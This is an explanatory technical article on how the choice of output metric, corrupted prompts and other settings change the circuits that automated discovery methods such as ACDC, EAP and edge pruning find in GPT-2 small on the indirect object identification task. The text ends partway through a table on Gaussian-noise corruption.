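# How metrics, corrupted inputs and settings change the circuits that discovery methods find

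## What goes into a circuit discovery run, and what comes out?

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searches the network for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for that behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, altering one component at a time and tracing the effects back from the output. Since 2023, several algorithms have automated the search. Each returns a list of connections that depends on settings the researcher chooses beforehand, and two researchers with equally defensible settings can get quite different lists.

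### The network as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

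Because the total is a plain sum, it comes apart again. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded text and each $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component. Each term in the sum is a separate connection from $j$ to $i$, so the whole model becomes a graph with heads and MLPs as nodes and these connections as edges. An edge can join components many layers apart.

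Most of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each, or 156 components. A head uses the residual stream three times: its query and key inputs settle which positions it attends to, and its value input settles what it copies from them. With separate edges for the three inputs, the model has 32,491 edges, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, confirms it with a direct count. Number the layers $b$ from 0 to 11. Before layer $b$ there are $1+13b$ sources: the embedded text and 13 components for each earlier layer. Every source sends an edge to each of the 36 head inputs in the layer. The MLP receives edges from the same sources and from the 12 heads beside it, and the final output receives one from all 157 sources:

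$$\sum_{b=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13b) + (13+13b)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

A circuit is a subset of these edges. There are $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets, so every method has to take shortcuts.

### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model must complete a sentence with the correct name. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it as the most-replicated task in circuit discovery. For example, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears only once in the prompt, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

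The metric was logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the right name was only 49%, and the logit difference doesn't show how much probability goes to words other than the two names.

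The names can come in two orders, ABBA or BABA, where A is the right answer, B is the repeated name, and the last letter is the word the model has to predict. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA. Some researchers mix the two orders. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses equal shares of each and drops the prompts on which the model fails.

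Each of these clean prompts needs a corrupted counterpart that lacks the information needed to solve the task. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, in the order ABC. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is intact, but no name repeats, so no name is the obvious answer. Hanna and colleagues used a milder corruption, changing only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves John and Mary about equally likely as answers.

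The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that John has already occurred. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from John, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Induction heads and previous token heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Negative name mover heads lower the model's confidence in the right answer, and backup name mover heads copy the name only when a researcher has disabled the regular name movers. Many later studies treat this circuit as the correct answer when testing algorithms, but people assembled it, and they may have included edges that do nothing and missed others that matter.

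### Patching

The basic experiment behind nearly all of this is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores every activation, meaning the numbers that each component outputs.
2. In the corrupt run, the model processes the corrupted prompt.
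3. In the patch run, the researcher swaps one component's activation for its value from the other run, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and measures how far the output moves.

In noising, the researcher puts a head's ABC activation into a run on the Mary-and-John prompt. If the logit difference collapses, the model needed something that this head carried. In denoising, the researcher puts a clean activation into a corrupt run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

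Patching a whole head changes what every later component receives from it. Patching an edge is narrower: one later component receives the corrupted value and all the others still receive the normal one. To test a complete circuit, the researcher patches every edge outside it at once. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u,$$

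where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupt run. The corrupted activation is only one possible stand-in for a missing edge; zeros and averages are others.

### Four ways to search

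*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, which starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, ACDC removes the incoming edges one at a time and measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned model. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays out permanently; otherwise ACDC restores it. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. The researcher has to set $\tau$, choose the metric (KL divergence is the default, but the logit difference also works) and fix the order in which ACDC tries the edges at each component. That order affected the results in one of the paper's experiments.

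**EAP.** Testing every edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge is the difference between its corrupted and clean activations, multiplied by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes:

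$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The researcher averages the scores over prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. The researcher chooses both $k$ and the metric, but KL divergence does not work here. It is at its minimum, zero, on an unpatched model, so every gradient is zero.

**EAP-IG** averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean prompts, expressed as vectors, because the gradient at the clean prompt can be close to zero even when a large change in the activation would matter a lot. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$ and picked edges by greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-ranked edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and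 Peyrard, 2026) compares the original method with a version that interpolates between internal activations and another that uses only the two endpoints.

**Mask learning.** Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. An edge carries its normal activation at 1, the corrupted one at 0, and a blend in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the circuit towards a target sparsity, the share of edges to remove. The method then keeps the edges whose masks are above a cutoff, such as 0.5, and removes the rest. The researcher chooses the loss, the target and the cutoff, along with less visible details such as what to mask. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with masks on edges alone, so they added a second set of masks that switch off whole components.

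All four procedures produce a list of edges, without an explanation of what the edges do. The researcher works that out separately, after the search.

### What the researcher has to choose

In Méloux and colleagues' general description, a method that scores edges computes an importance score for each edge on each pair of prompts, averages the scores over the prompts, and applies a selection rule that turns the averages into a subgraph. Researchers have to make choices before the first of these stages and at every stage.

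| Choice | Options in published work |
|---|---|
| Output metric | Logit difference, probability difference, KL divergence |
| Clean prompts | Templates, name orders, number of examples, whether to drop prompts the model gets wrong |
| Corrupted prompts | Three new names, or a change to the repeated name only |
| Replacement value | Corrupted activation, average activation, zeros, noise |
| What to cut | Whole components or single edges; all token positions or particular ones |
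| Size of the circuit | Threshold, number of edges, target sparsity |
| Scoring and search | Real patching or a gradient estimate; order of removal; ranking or greedy selection |
| Averaging | Mean or median over prompts |

The field has no standard combination of settings. Miller and colleagues tabulated the ablation methods of seven published studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. Mahale calls one complete set of choices a specification, and built a large grid of specifications using only options that published implementations already offer, so the grid varies settings that people actually use.

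### Scoring a circuit

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. For the IOI task the common measure is the percentage of the logit difference recovered,

$$100 \cdot \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}},$$

where $d_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the intact model and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the logit difference that remains once the researcher has ablated everything outside the circuit. The hand-made IOI circuit scored 87%, which is a logit difference of about 3.1 where the full model has 3.56. Scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 100. A circuit without the negative name movers could exceed 100%, and a negative score means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name.

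Hanna and colleagues use a slightly different scale, subtracting the model's performance on corrupted prompts from both the fraction's numerator and its denominator. A score of 0 then means the circuit does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts, and 1 means it does as well as the full model. When the corruption leaves the two names about equally likely, the subtracted performance is near zero and the two scales give nearly the same score.

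Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation. A high score means that it is, but some other set of edges might be sufficient too.

### Comparing two circuits

Researchers mostly compare the circuits from two runs using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 200-edge circuits that share 100 edges score only 100/300, or 0.33. Differences in size also lower the score, so a 100-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 400-edge one scores 0.25.

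Some overlap arises by luck. Draw two circuits of $k$ edges at random from a graph with $E$ edges. Each edge of the first has a chance $k/E$ of being in the second, so on average they share $k^2/E$ edges, and together they cover about $2k - k^2/E$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2E-k}.$$

For $k = 200$ in GPT-2 small, the chance overlap is $200/64{,}782$, or about 0.003, which means the two random circuits share about one edge. The chance overlap rises to 0.008 at 500 edges and 0.18 at 10,000 edges.

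Almost any real resemblance between small circuits therefore beats chance, and Mahale warns that beating chance is not much of an achievement. Hanna and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They measured the overlap between circuits for different tasks and often found values between 0.05 and 0.15. Two IOI circuits with an overlap of 0.1 are thus far above the random level but no more alike than circuits for different tasks often are. Components overlap more than edges do because there are only 156 components. In the same experiments, every pair of tasks had a component overlap of at least 0.25.

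### A model with two copies

A small example shows the difference between faithfulness and overlap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines a model whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes each copy the input, $A := X$ and $B := X$, and the output is $Y := A \text{ or } B$, which is 1 if either node is 1. The full model therefore reproduces its input.

Now keep only some of the nodes and set the others to 0:

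| Input $X$ | Full model | Only $A$ kept | Only $B$ kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only $A$ kept, the output is "$A$ or 0", which equals $A$ and therefore $X$. The same holds for $B$. Either node alone matches the full model on every input, and removing both makes the output wrong whenever $X$ is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ share no nodes, so their Jaccard overlap is zero, but they are both perfectly faithful and equally small, so we can't use faithfulness or size to choose between them.

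## Does the choice of output metric change which circuit is found?

Yes, the choice of metric can change the circuit, sometimes including most of its edges. A discovery method keeps an edge if removing it changes the metric, which is a number computed from the model's output. An edge that is essential under one metric can therefore be useless under another.

### Four metrics

Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the logits of the right and wrong names after the researcher ablates part of the model. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the ablated model gives to token $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the intact model gives it.

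| Metric | Formula | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_A - \ell_B$ | A wide gap between the two names, whatever happens to other words |
| Answer probability | $q_A = e^{\ell_A} / \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$ | A right name that beats every other token |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$ | A copy of the full model's whole distribution, errors included |
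| Task cross-entropy (lower is better) | $-\log q_A$ | A right name with as much probability as possible, even more than the full model gives it |

The logit difference depends on only two tokens. Every probability has the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one probability by another, so $\ell_A - \ell_B = \log(q_A/q_B)$.

Cross-entropy is the negative log of the answer probability, so the two metrics rank circuits the same way on a single prompt. Their averages over many prompts can rank circuits differently, because a few prompts with an answer probability near zero add a great deal to the cross-entropy. If the softmax covers only the two names, cross-entropy becomes $\log(1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)})$, which is a decreasing function of the logit difference.

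KL divergence becomes cross-entropy if we replace the full model's distribution with one that puts all its probability on the right answer. This changes the target a lot on the IOI task, where GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. A circuit with a KL of zero must therefore leave about half the probability on other words, in the same proportions as the full model. A circuit trained on cross-entropy improves its score by moving that probability onto the right name.

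### A component that promotes both names

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logits of both names. With the component in place the right name has a logit of 3 and the wrong name a logit of 1, and the exponentials of all other tokens' logits add up to 20. The probability of the right name is

$$q_A = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1 + 20} = \frac{20.1}{42.8} \approx 0.47.$$

Remove the component and the two logits fall to 1 and −1:

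$$q_A = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^{-1} + 20} = \frac{2.72}{23.1} \approx 0.12.$$

| | With the component | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Answer probability | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| KL from the full model | 0 | 0.45 |

If a single edge accounted for this whole effect, ACDC would remove it at any positive threshold when using logit difference, but would keep it at any threshold below 0.45 when using KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0575 for the IOI circuit in their main figure.

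A component can also have a large effect on the logit difference and little effect on KL. Suppose the right name's logit is again 3, the exponentiated logits of the other tokens again sum to 20, and a component lowers the wrong name's logit from −1 to −3. Removing the component cuts the logit difference from 6 to 4, a third of the total. But the wrong name already had almost no probability, so the right name's probability falls only from 0.500 to 0.497, and the KL is about 0.005. ACDC with KL and the same threshold of 0.0575 would remove this component. The KL circuit can therefore lack parts of the logit-difference circuit as well as contain extra ones.

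The right circuit depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, discuss a head that raises the logits of all names. They argue that it may be important to the output but doesn't belong in the IOI circuit, and they recommend logit difference because it cancels out the head's effect. That is a good argument if the researcher wants to explain how GPT-2 picks "Mary" over "John", but an explanation of how GPT-2 comes to output "Mary" at all would have to include the head, which logit difference hides.

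### Why probability can miss harmful components

Some components lower the right answer's score, such as the two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that denoising can miss these components when the metric is the answer's probability. They denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

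The corrupted prompt in the main IOI experiment has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes John the right answer. The original answer's probability in the corrupted run was 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so the most negative effect a head could have was −0.03, and the detection limit was −0.027. Head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), one of the two negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022, so it went undetected when probability was the metric, but it was detected with both logit difference and KL.

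Corrupting the prompts with three unrelated names instead lowered the original answer's probability to 0.0005. This left almost no room for a negative effect, so the probability metric missed both negative heads. Logit difference still detected them because logits have no lower bound.

This floor is a problem for denoising in particular. If a researcher starts from the clean run instead, the right name has a probability near 0.5, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise when a harmful head is removed. On a task where the model is almost certain of the answer, though, the probability would already be close to its ceiling of 1 and could barely rise.

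In the main IOI experiment, probability and logit difference detected the same number of heads in every other class, so the choice of metric changed the result by one head. The metric mattered more for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs at each position and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. With a noise-based corruption, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77 respectively, so which position looked more important depended on the metric.

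The shape of the softmax probably explains much of this gap. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.027, but from 0.30 to 0.54. A probability metric therefore scores strong patches much higher than weak ones for the same increase in the logit.

These were tests of single components, not of complete circuits, and they can't tell us how far two discovered circuits would differ.

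### Why EAP fails with KL

The metric also limits which algorithm a researcher can use. EAP can't work with KL, because the gradient is zero on the clean run, and a short derivation shows why. Since $\log q_k = \ell_k - \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, and the probabilities $p_k$ add up to 1, we can write the divergence as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k p_k \log p_k - \sum_k p_k \ell_k + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}.$$

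The first term doesn't depend on the ablated model. Differentiating the other two with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial \ell_k} = q_k - p_k.$$

Nothing is ablated on the clean run, so $q_k = p_k$ for every token and all these derivatives are zero. Backpropagation multiplies them by further terms to get the gradient at each internal activation, so those gradients are zero too. EAP therefore scores every edge zero, however important it is, and cannot rank the edges. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics for this reason.

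The other metrics don't have this problem. On any run, the derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the logits are 1 for the right name, −1 for the wrong name and 0 for everything else. For cross-entropy, they are $q_k - 1$ for the right answer and $q_k$ for everything else, so they are all zero only if the model is already certain of the right answer.

In the both-names example, the linear estimate of the fall in answer probability is 0.44 and the true fall is 0.35, so the estimate is crude but usable. For KL, the linear estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.45, because EAP keeps only the linear term and KL grows with the square of the change in the logits near its minimum.

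EAP-IG avoids this because it takes most of its gradients at blended prompts, where $q$ and $p$ differ. If the two names' logits in the example rise evenly along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.37. The fifth point is the clean prompt, which contributes nothing, so the estimate comes entirely from the other four.

KL also helped in experiments by Hanna and colleagues. On the IOI task, EAP and EAP-IG circuits chosen by logit difference got stuck at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. They saw this shortfall only with logit difference, not with KL. On a task where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with KL reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while EAP was about halfway there.

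### KL against logit difference in ACDC

Conmy and colleagues ran the same search with KL and with each task's own metric, which was logit difference for IOI and Docstring and probability difference for Greater-Than. In Docstring, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function with the next argument's name. They compared the edges each search found with circuits that people had assembled by hand, and scored the agreement by the area under a curve that plots correct edges against false ones over all thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. They also tested Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns masks over whole components.

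| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

The choice of metric makes a very large difference to ACDC's results on two tasks, and on Greater-Than one metric gives a good result and the other a useless one. According to the paper's text, ACDC does better on Docstring with the task metric, but the areas in its table slightly favour KL. For Subnetwork Probing, the metric makes a clear difference only on IOI. The harm therefore depends on both the metric and the search rule, so a researcher can't assume that what holds for one algorithm holds for another without checking.

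Conmy and colleagues attribute the difference between the metrics to over-optimisation. KL divergence is lowest when the circuit's output matches the model's. Logit difference has no upper limit, so a search that maximises it can produce a circuit that does the task better than the model does, and therefore misdescribes the model. Some of their IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with around 4 for the full GPT-2 model.

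Aiming for the model's own logit difference instead of the largest one is an obvious fix, but it proved unstable. While the circuit's logit difference is above the target, removing a component that raises it brings it closer to the target, so ACDC discards components that it would keep if the circuit were below the target. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. During one run of an early modified version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

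KL has problems of its own, as the Docstring circuits show:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Assembled by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

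The 34-edge KL circuit closely resembles the hand-made one, and both prefer a wrong argument name on average. The first table gives high scores to circuits that resemble the reference circuit, whether or not they can do the task. The logit-difference circuit and the larger KL circuit both include a supporting head, 1.2, that the 34-edge KL circuit lacks. The missing head can't be attributed to KL alone, because the threshold also affects which heads are included.

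Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they tried. It also works for any next-word task, since it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one. The evidence for this ranking is decent for ACDC, to the extent that the hand-made reference circuits are reliable.

### What happens to negative components

ACDC with logit difference did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. This was unavoidable because cutting a harmful edge raises the logit difference, and ACDC removes any edge whose removal doesn't lower it. With KL divergence, cutting a harmful edge counts as damage because it moves the output away from the full model's. Even so, ACDC recovered these heads only at very low thresholds. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some to heads that are not in the hand-made circuit.

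This problem comes from how Hanna and colleagues ranked edges, not from logit difference itself. They ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a harmful edge ranks as high as a helpful one with an equally large effect. They point out that ranking by signed scores would drop the harmful parts and give better-performing circuits.

EAP-IG may still leave out components that hurt task performance when KL is the metric. Hanna and colleagues raised this possibility for their fully faithful "gems" circuit, because circuits chosen by actual patching never did as well. Its score may be so high because it lacks important heads that lower the model's performance. The faithfulness score can't settle this, because it rises when such heads are missing.

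### Does KL make mask learning more stable?

Gradient descent on masks starts from random values, so two runs with different random seeds can end in different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares runs of Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning with different seeds, both under the method's original KL loss and under a task cross-entropy loss.

| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average circuit size | Accuracy |
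|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI, cross-entropy | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Docstring, KL | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Docstring, cross-entropy | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

Two IOI circuits of average size share about half their edges at an overlap of 0.34, and about one edge in eight at 0.064. The paper's explanation is that a circuit trained on KL has to match the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so it keeps edges that preserve the model's general output but have little to do with the task. On this view, the KL runs overlap mostly because they all have to preserve that general output.

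Parts of the table fit this well. The KL circuits are 56% larger on IOI and almost twice as large on Docstring, but the additional edges don't make them more accurate. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the circuit makes the right choice, so edges that only affect the probabilities of other tokens in the vocabulary would not raise it.

Chance overlap explains little of the difference between 0.34 and 0.064, even though larger circuits overlap more by chance. The formula from the previous section gives a chance level of 0.008 for two 499-edge circuits and 0.005 for two 320-edge ones. On Docstring the chance levels are about 0.06 and 0.03, which also explains little. Circuit size could still matter for another reason: a run with room for 500 edges can keep several interchangeable ones, while a run with room for 320 can keep only some of them, and which ones it keeps varies with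 the seed.

The lowest overlap is also harsh, since it describes only the worst pair of runs. A less harsh measure is the average circuit size divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one run. An average IOI circuit contains 63% of those edges under KL and 50% under cross-entropy. If both losses had the same number of runs, KL circuits are still more consistent, but by much less than the lowest overlaps of 0.34 and 0.064 suggest.

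So the explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. Training with both losses to the same circuit size would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of size. Another test would be to compute KL over only the two names. If the runs overlap because KL covers the whole vocabulary, the overlap should then fall towards the cross-entropy level. A third test would be to check whether the 226 edges that all the IOI runs share under KL also appear in KL circuits for unrelated tasks. Many of them should if they are general-purpose edges.

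Until someone does this, agreement between KL runs is weak evidence that they have found *the* IOI mechanism. KL runs don't always agree anyway, since ACDC with KL returns different circuits when the search order changes.

### Averages of percentages

Even after settling on logit difference, a researcher has to decide how to average it. One can average over prompts first and then take the percentage recovered, or take a percentage for each prompt and average those:

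$$100\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{full}}]} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 100\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}\right].$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and the circuit has 3, which is 75% of the model's value. On a second prompt, the full model has 0.5 and the circuit has 1, which is 200%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average gives $100 \cdot 2/2.25 = 89\%$, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. The same circuit therefore looks slightly too weak by the first formula and much too strong by the second.

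The first formula gives each prompt a weight in proportion to the full model's logit difference, so prompts on which the model barely prefers the right name hardly count. The second formula gives all prompts equal weight. If $r$ is the fraction recovered on a prompt, the second score exceeds the first by

$$-100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\, d_{\text{full}})}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{full}}]},$$

which is positive whenever the circuit recovers a larger fraction on the prompts where the model's own preference is weak.

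Miller and colleagues found that the second formula gave the hand-made IOI circuit substantially higher scores than the first, which Wang and colleagues had used to get their 87%. They also found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Such scores arise easily when the full model's logit difference is small. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit recovers 30,000%. A few such prompts can dominate the average in the second formula. The first formula is less sensitive to them, but it can give a good score to a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and falls short on the rest.

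The order of averaging changes a finished circuit's score but not its edges. It can still affect which circuit a researcher reports. For instance, Hanna and colleagues compared tasks using the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Under a cutoff like that, a formula that gives higher scores lets a smaller circuit qualify.

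## How do the corrupted prompts decide what the circuit explains?

Patching can only reveal a component whose activation differs between the clean prompt and the corrupted one. Cutting an edge from component $u$ changes what the receiving component reads by the corrupted output minus the clean one:

$$z'_u - z_u.$$

When a component's output is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, swapping one for the other leaves the model's output unchanged. ACDC then removes the edge at any positive threshold. EAP gives the edge a score of exactly zero, because its formula multiplies the difference between the component's two outputs by the gradient. Both results hold no matter how important the component is to the model's performance.

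Suppose GPT-2 small has a head that detects when the next word should be a name. The head does the same job after "John gave a drink to" and after "Naomi gave a drink to", so a circuit found with that pair of prompts will leave it out. More generally, Miller and colleagues write that replacing activations with those from other prompts deletes the information that varies across the prompts and preserves whatever is constant.

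A difference in activation doesn't guarantee detection, since the difference may have no effect on the metric.

### What each IOI corruption removes

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supplies eight corrupted versions of every IOI prompt. The table shows four of these and two from other studies. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

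| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Gary and Nora …, Naomi gave | None | All the names; no name repeats | Grammar, the need for a name |
| When Mary and John …, Sally gave | None | No name repeats | Both candidate names and their order |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | Which name repeats, and where it first stood | Both candidates and their order; some name repeats |
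| When John and Mary …, John gave | Mary | Where the repeated name first stood | Which name repeats |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | John | Which name repeats | Where the repeated name first stood |
| When Alice and Bob …, John gave | None | Both candidate names; no name repeats | The last name |

The label "ABC" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for prompts with three new names (Gary, Nora, Naomi), while Mueller and colleagues use it for the version that changes only the final name (Sally).

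A corrupted prompt with three new names should change the output of every class of head in the hand-made circuit. Wang and colleagues chose this corruption for their ablations because ordinary IOI prompts, even averaged together, would still carry the information that some name repeats.

With "Sally", the heads that detect repetition should still show up, and so should the S-inhibition heads that depend on them. The name movers should too, because without the repeated "John" they no longer favor Mary over John. But the previous token heads should disappear. Each activation in GPT-2 depends only on the current and earlier words, so every activation before the changed word is identical in the two prompts. The previous token heads contribute to this circuit at "went", the word after the first "John", where they record that the preceding word was "John". Their output there can't differ, because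 "went" comes before the changed word. Their outputs may differ later in the sentence, but the induction heads don't need those outputs.

Mueller and colleagues use the "Sally" corruption to find circuits, as Hanna and colleagues did. An algorithm that misses the previous token heads under this corruption may therefore be working correctly, even though a comparison with the hand-made circuit would count the missing heads as errors.

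Replacing the last "John" with "Mary" leaves out the same components, along with any component that only signals that a name is repeated, because a name repeats in both prompts. A component that signals which name is repeated, or where that name first appeared, should remain in the circuit.

### Do the expected heads appear?

The clearest check comes from Wang and colleagues' work on the S-inhibition heads, which send the name movers two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. To find the source of the position signal, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs from sentences where the position was different. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop.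 A researcher who used only the second kind of sentence would conclude that the duplicate token and induction heads hardly matter.

Zhang and Nanda compared two other corruptions by denoising one head at a time, with logit difference as the metric. When they replaced the last "John" with "Mary", they found seven heads: three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the two induction heads, one of the three name movers and both negative name movers. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the last "John", they found five: all three name movers and both negative name movers. Only three of the nine heads found appear in both lists, an overlap of 0.33, although the model, task, metric and clean prompts were the same.

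The S-inhibition heads are missing from the second list even though their activations change, because denoising restores their clean output in a corrupted prompt where the first name is "Alice". The restored output makes the name movers attend to the first name again, so they copy "Alice", which doesn't raise "Mary" relative to "John". In the other corrupted prompt the first name is still "Mary", so restoring the same output does raise "Mary".

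By the same reasoning, denoising with three new names should also hide the S-inhibition heads. Noising should not hide them, because the clean prompt still contains both candidates. Wang and colleagues did find all four S-inhibition heads by patching three-name activations into clean runs. So the heads that patching finds depend on both the corrupted prompt and the direction of patching.

Replacing "John" with "Mary" changes the position that the duplicate token heads output, so we would expect these heads to be detected, but neither of the two main ones passed Zhang and Nanda's detection limit. Restoring one such head leaves the others indicating the wrong name, which may make its individual effect too small to detect. The limit also depends on the spread of all the effects, so large effects from the S-inhibition heads make it harder for other heads to pass. This may also be why two name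 movers are missing from the first list.

### Noise instead of another word

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by adding random numbers to a word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda compared this Gaussian noise with token replacement. Using 500 IOI prompts, they repeated the test that replaces the last "John" with "Mary", but added noise to the embedding of that "John" instead. The table gives the number of heads they detected in each class.

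| Metric and corruption | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
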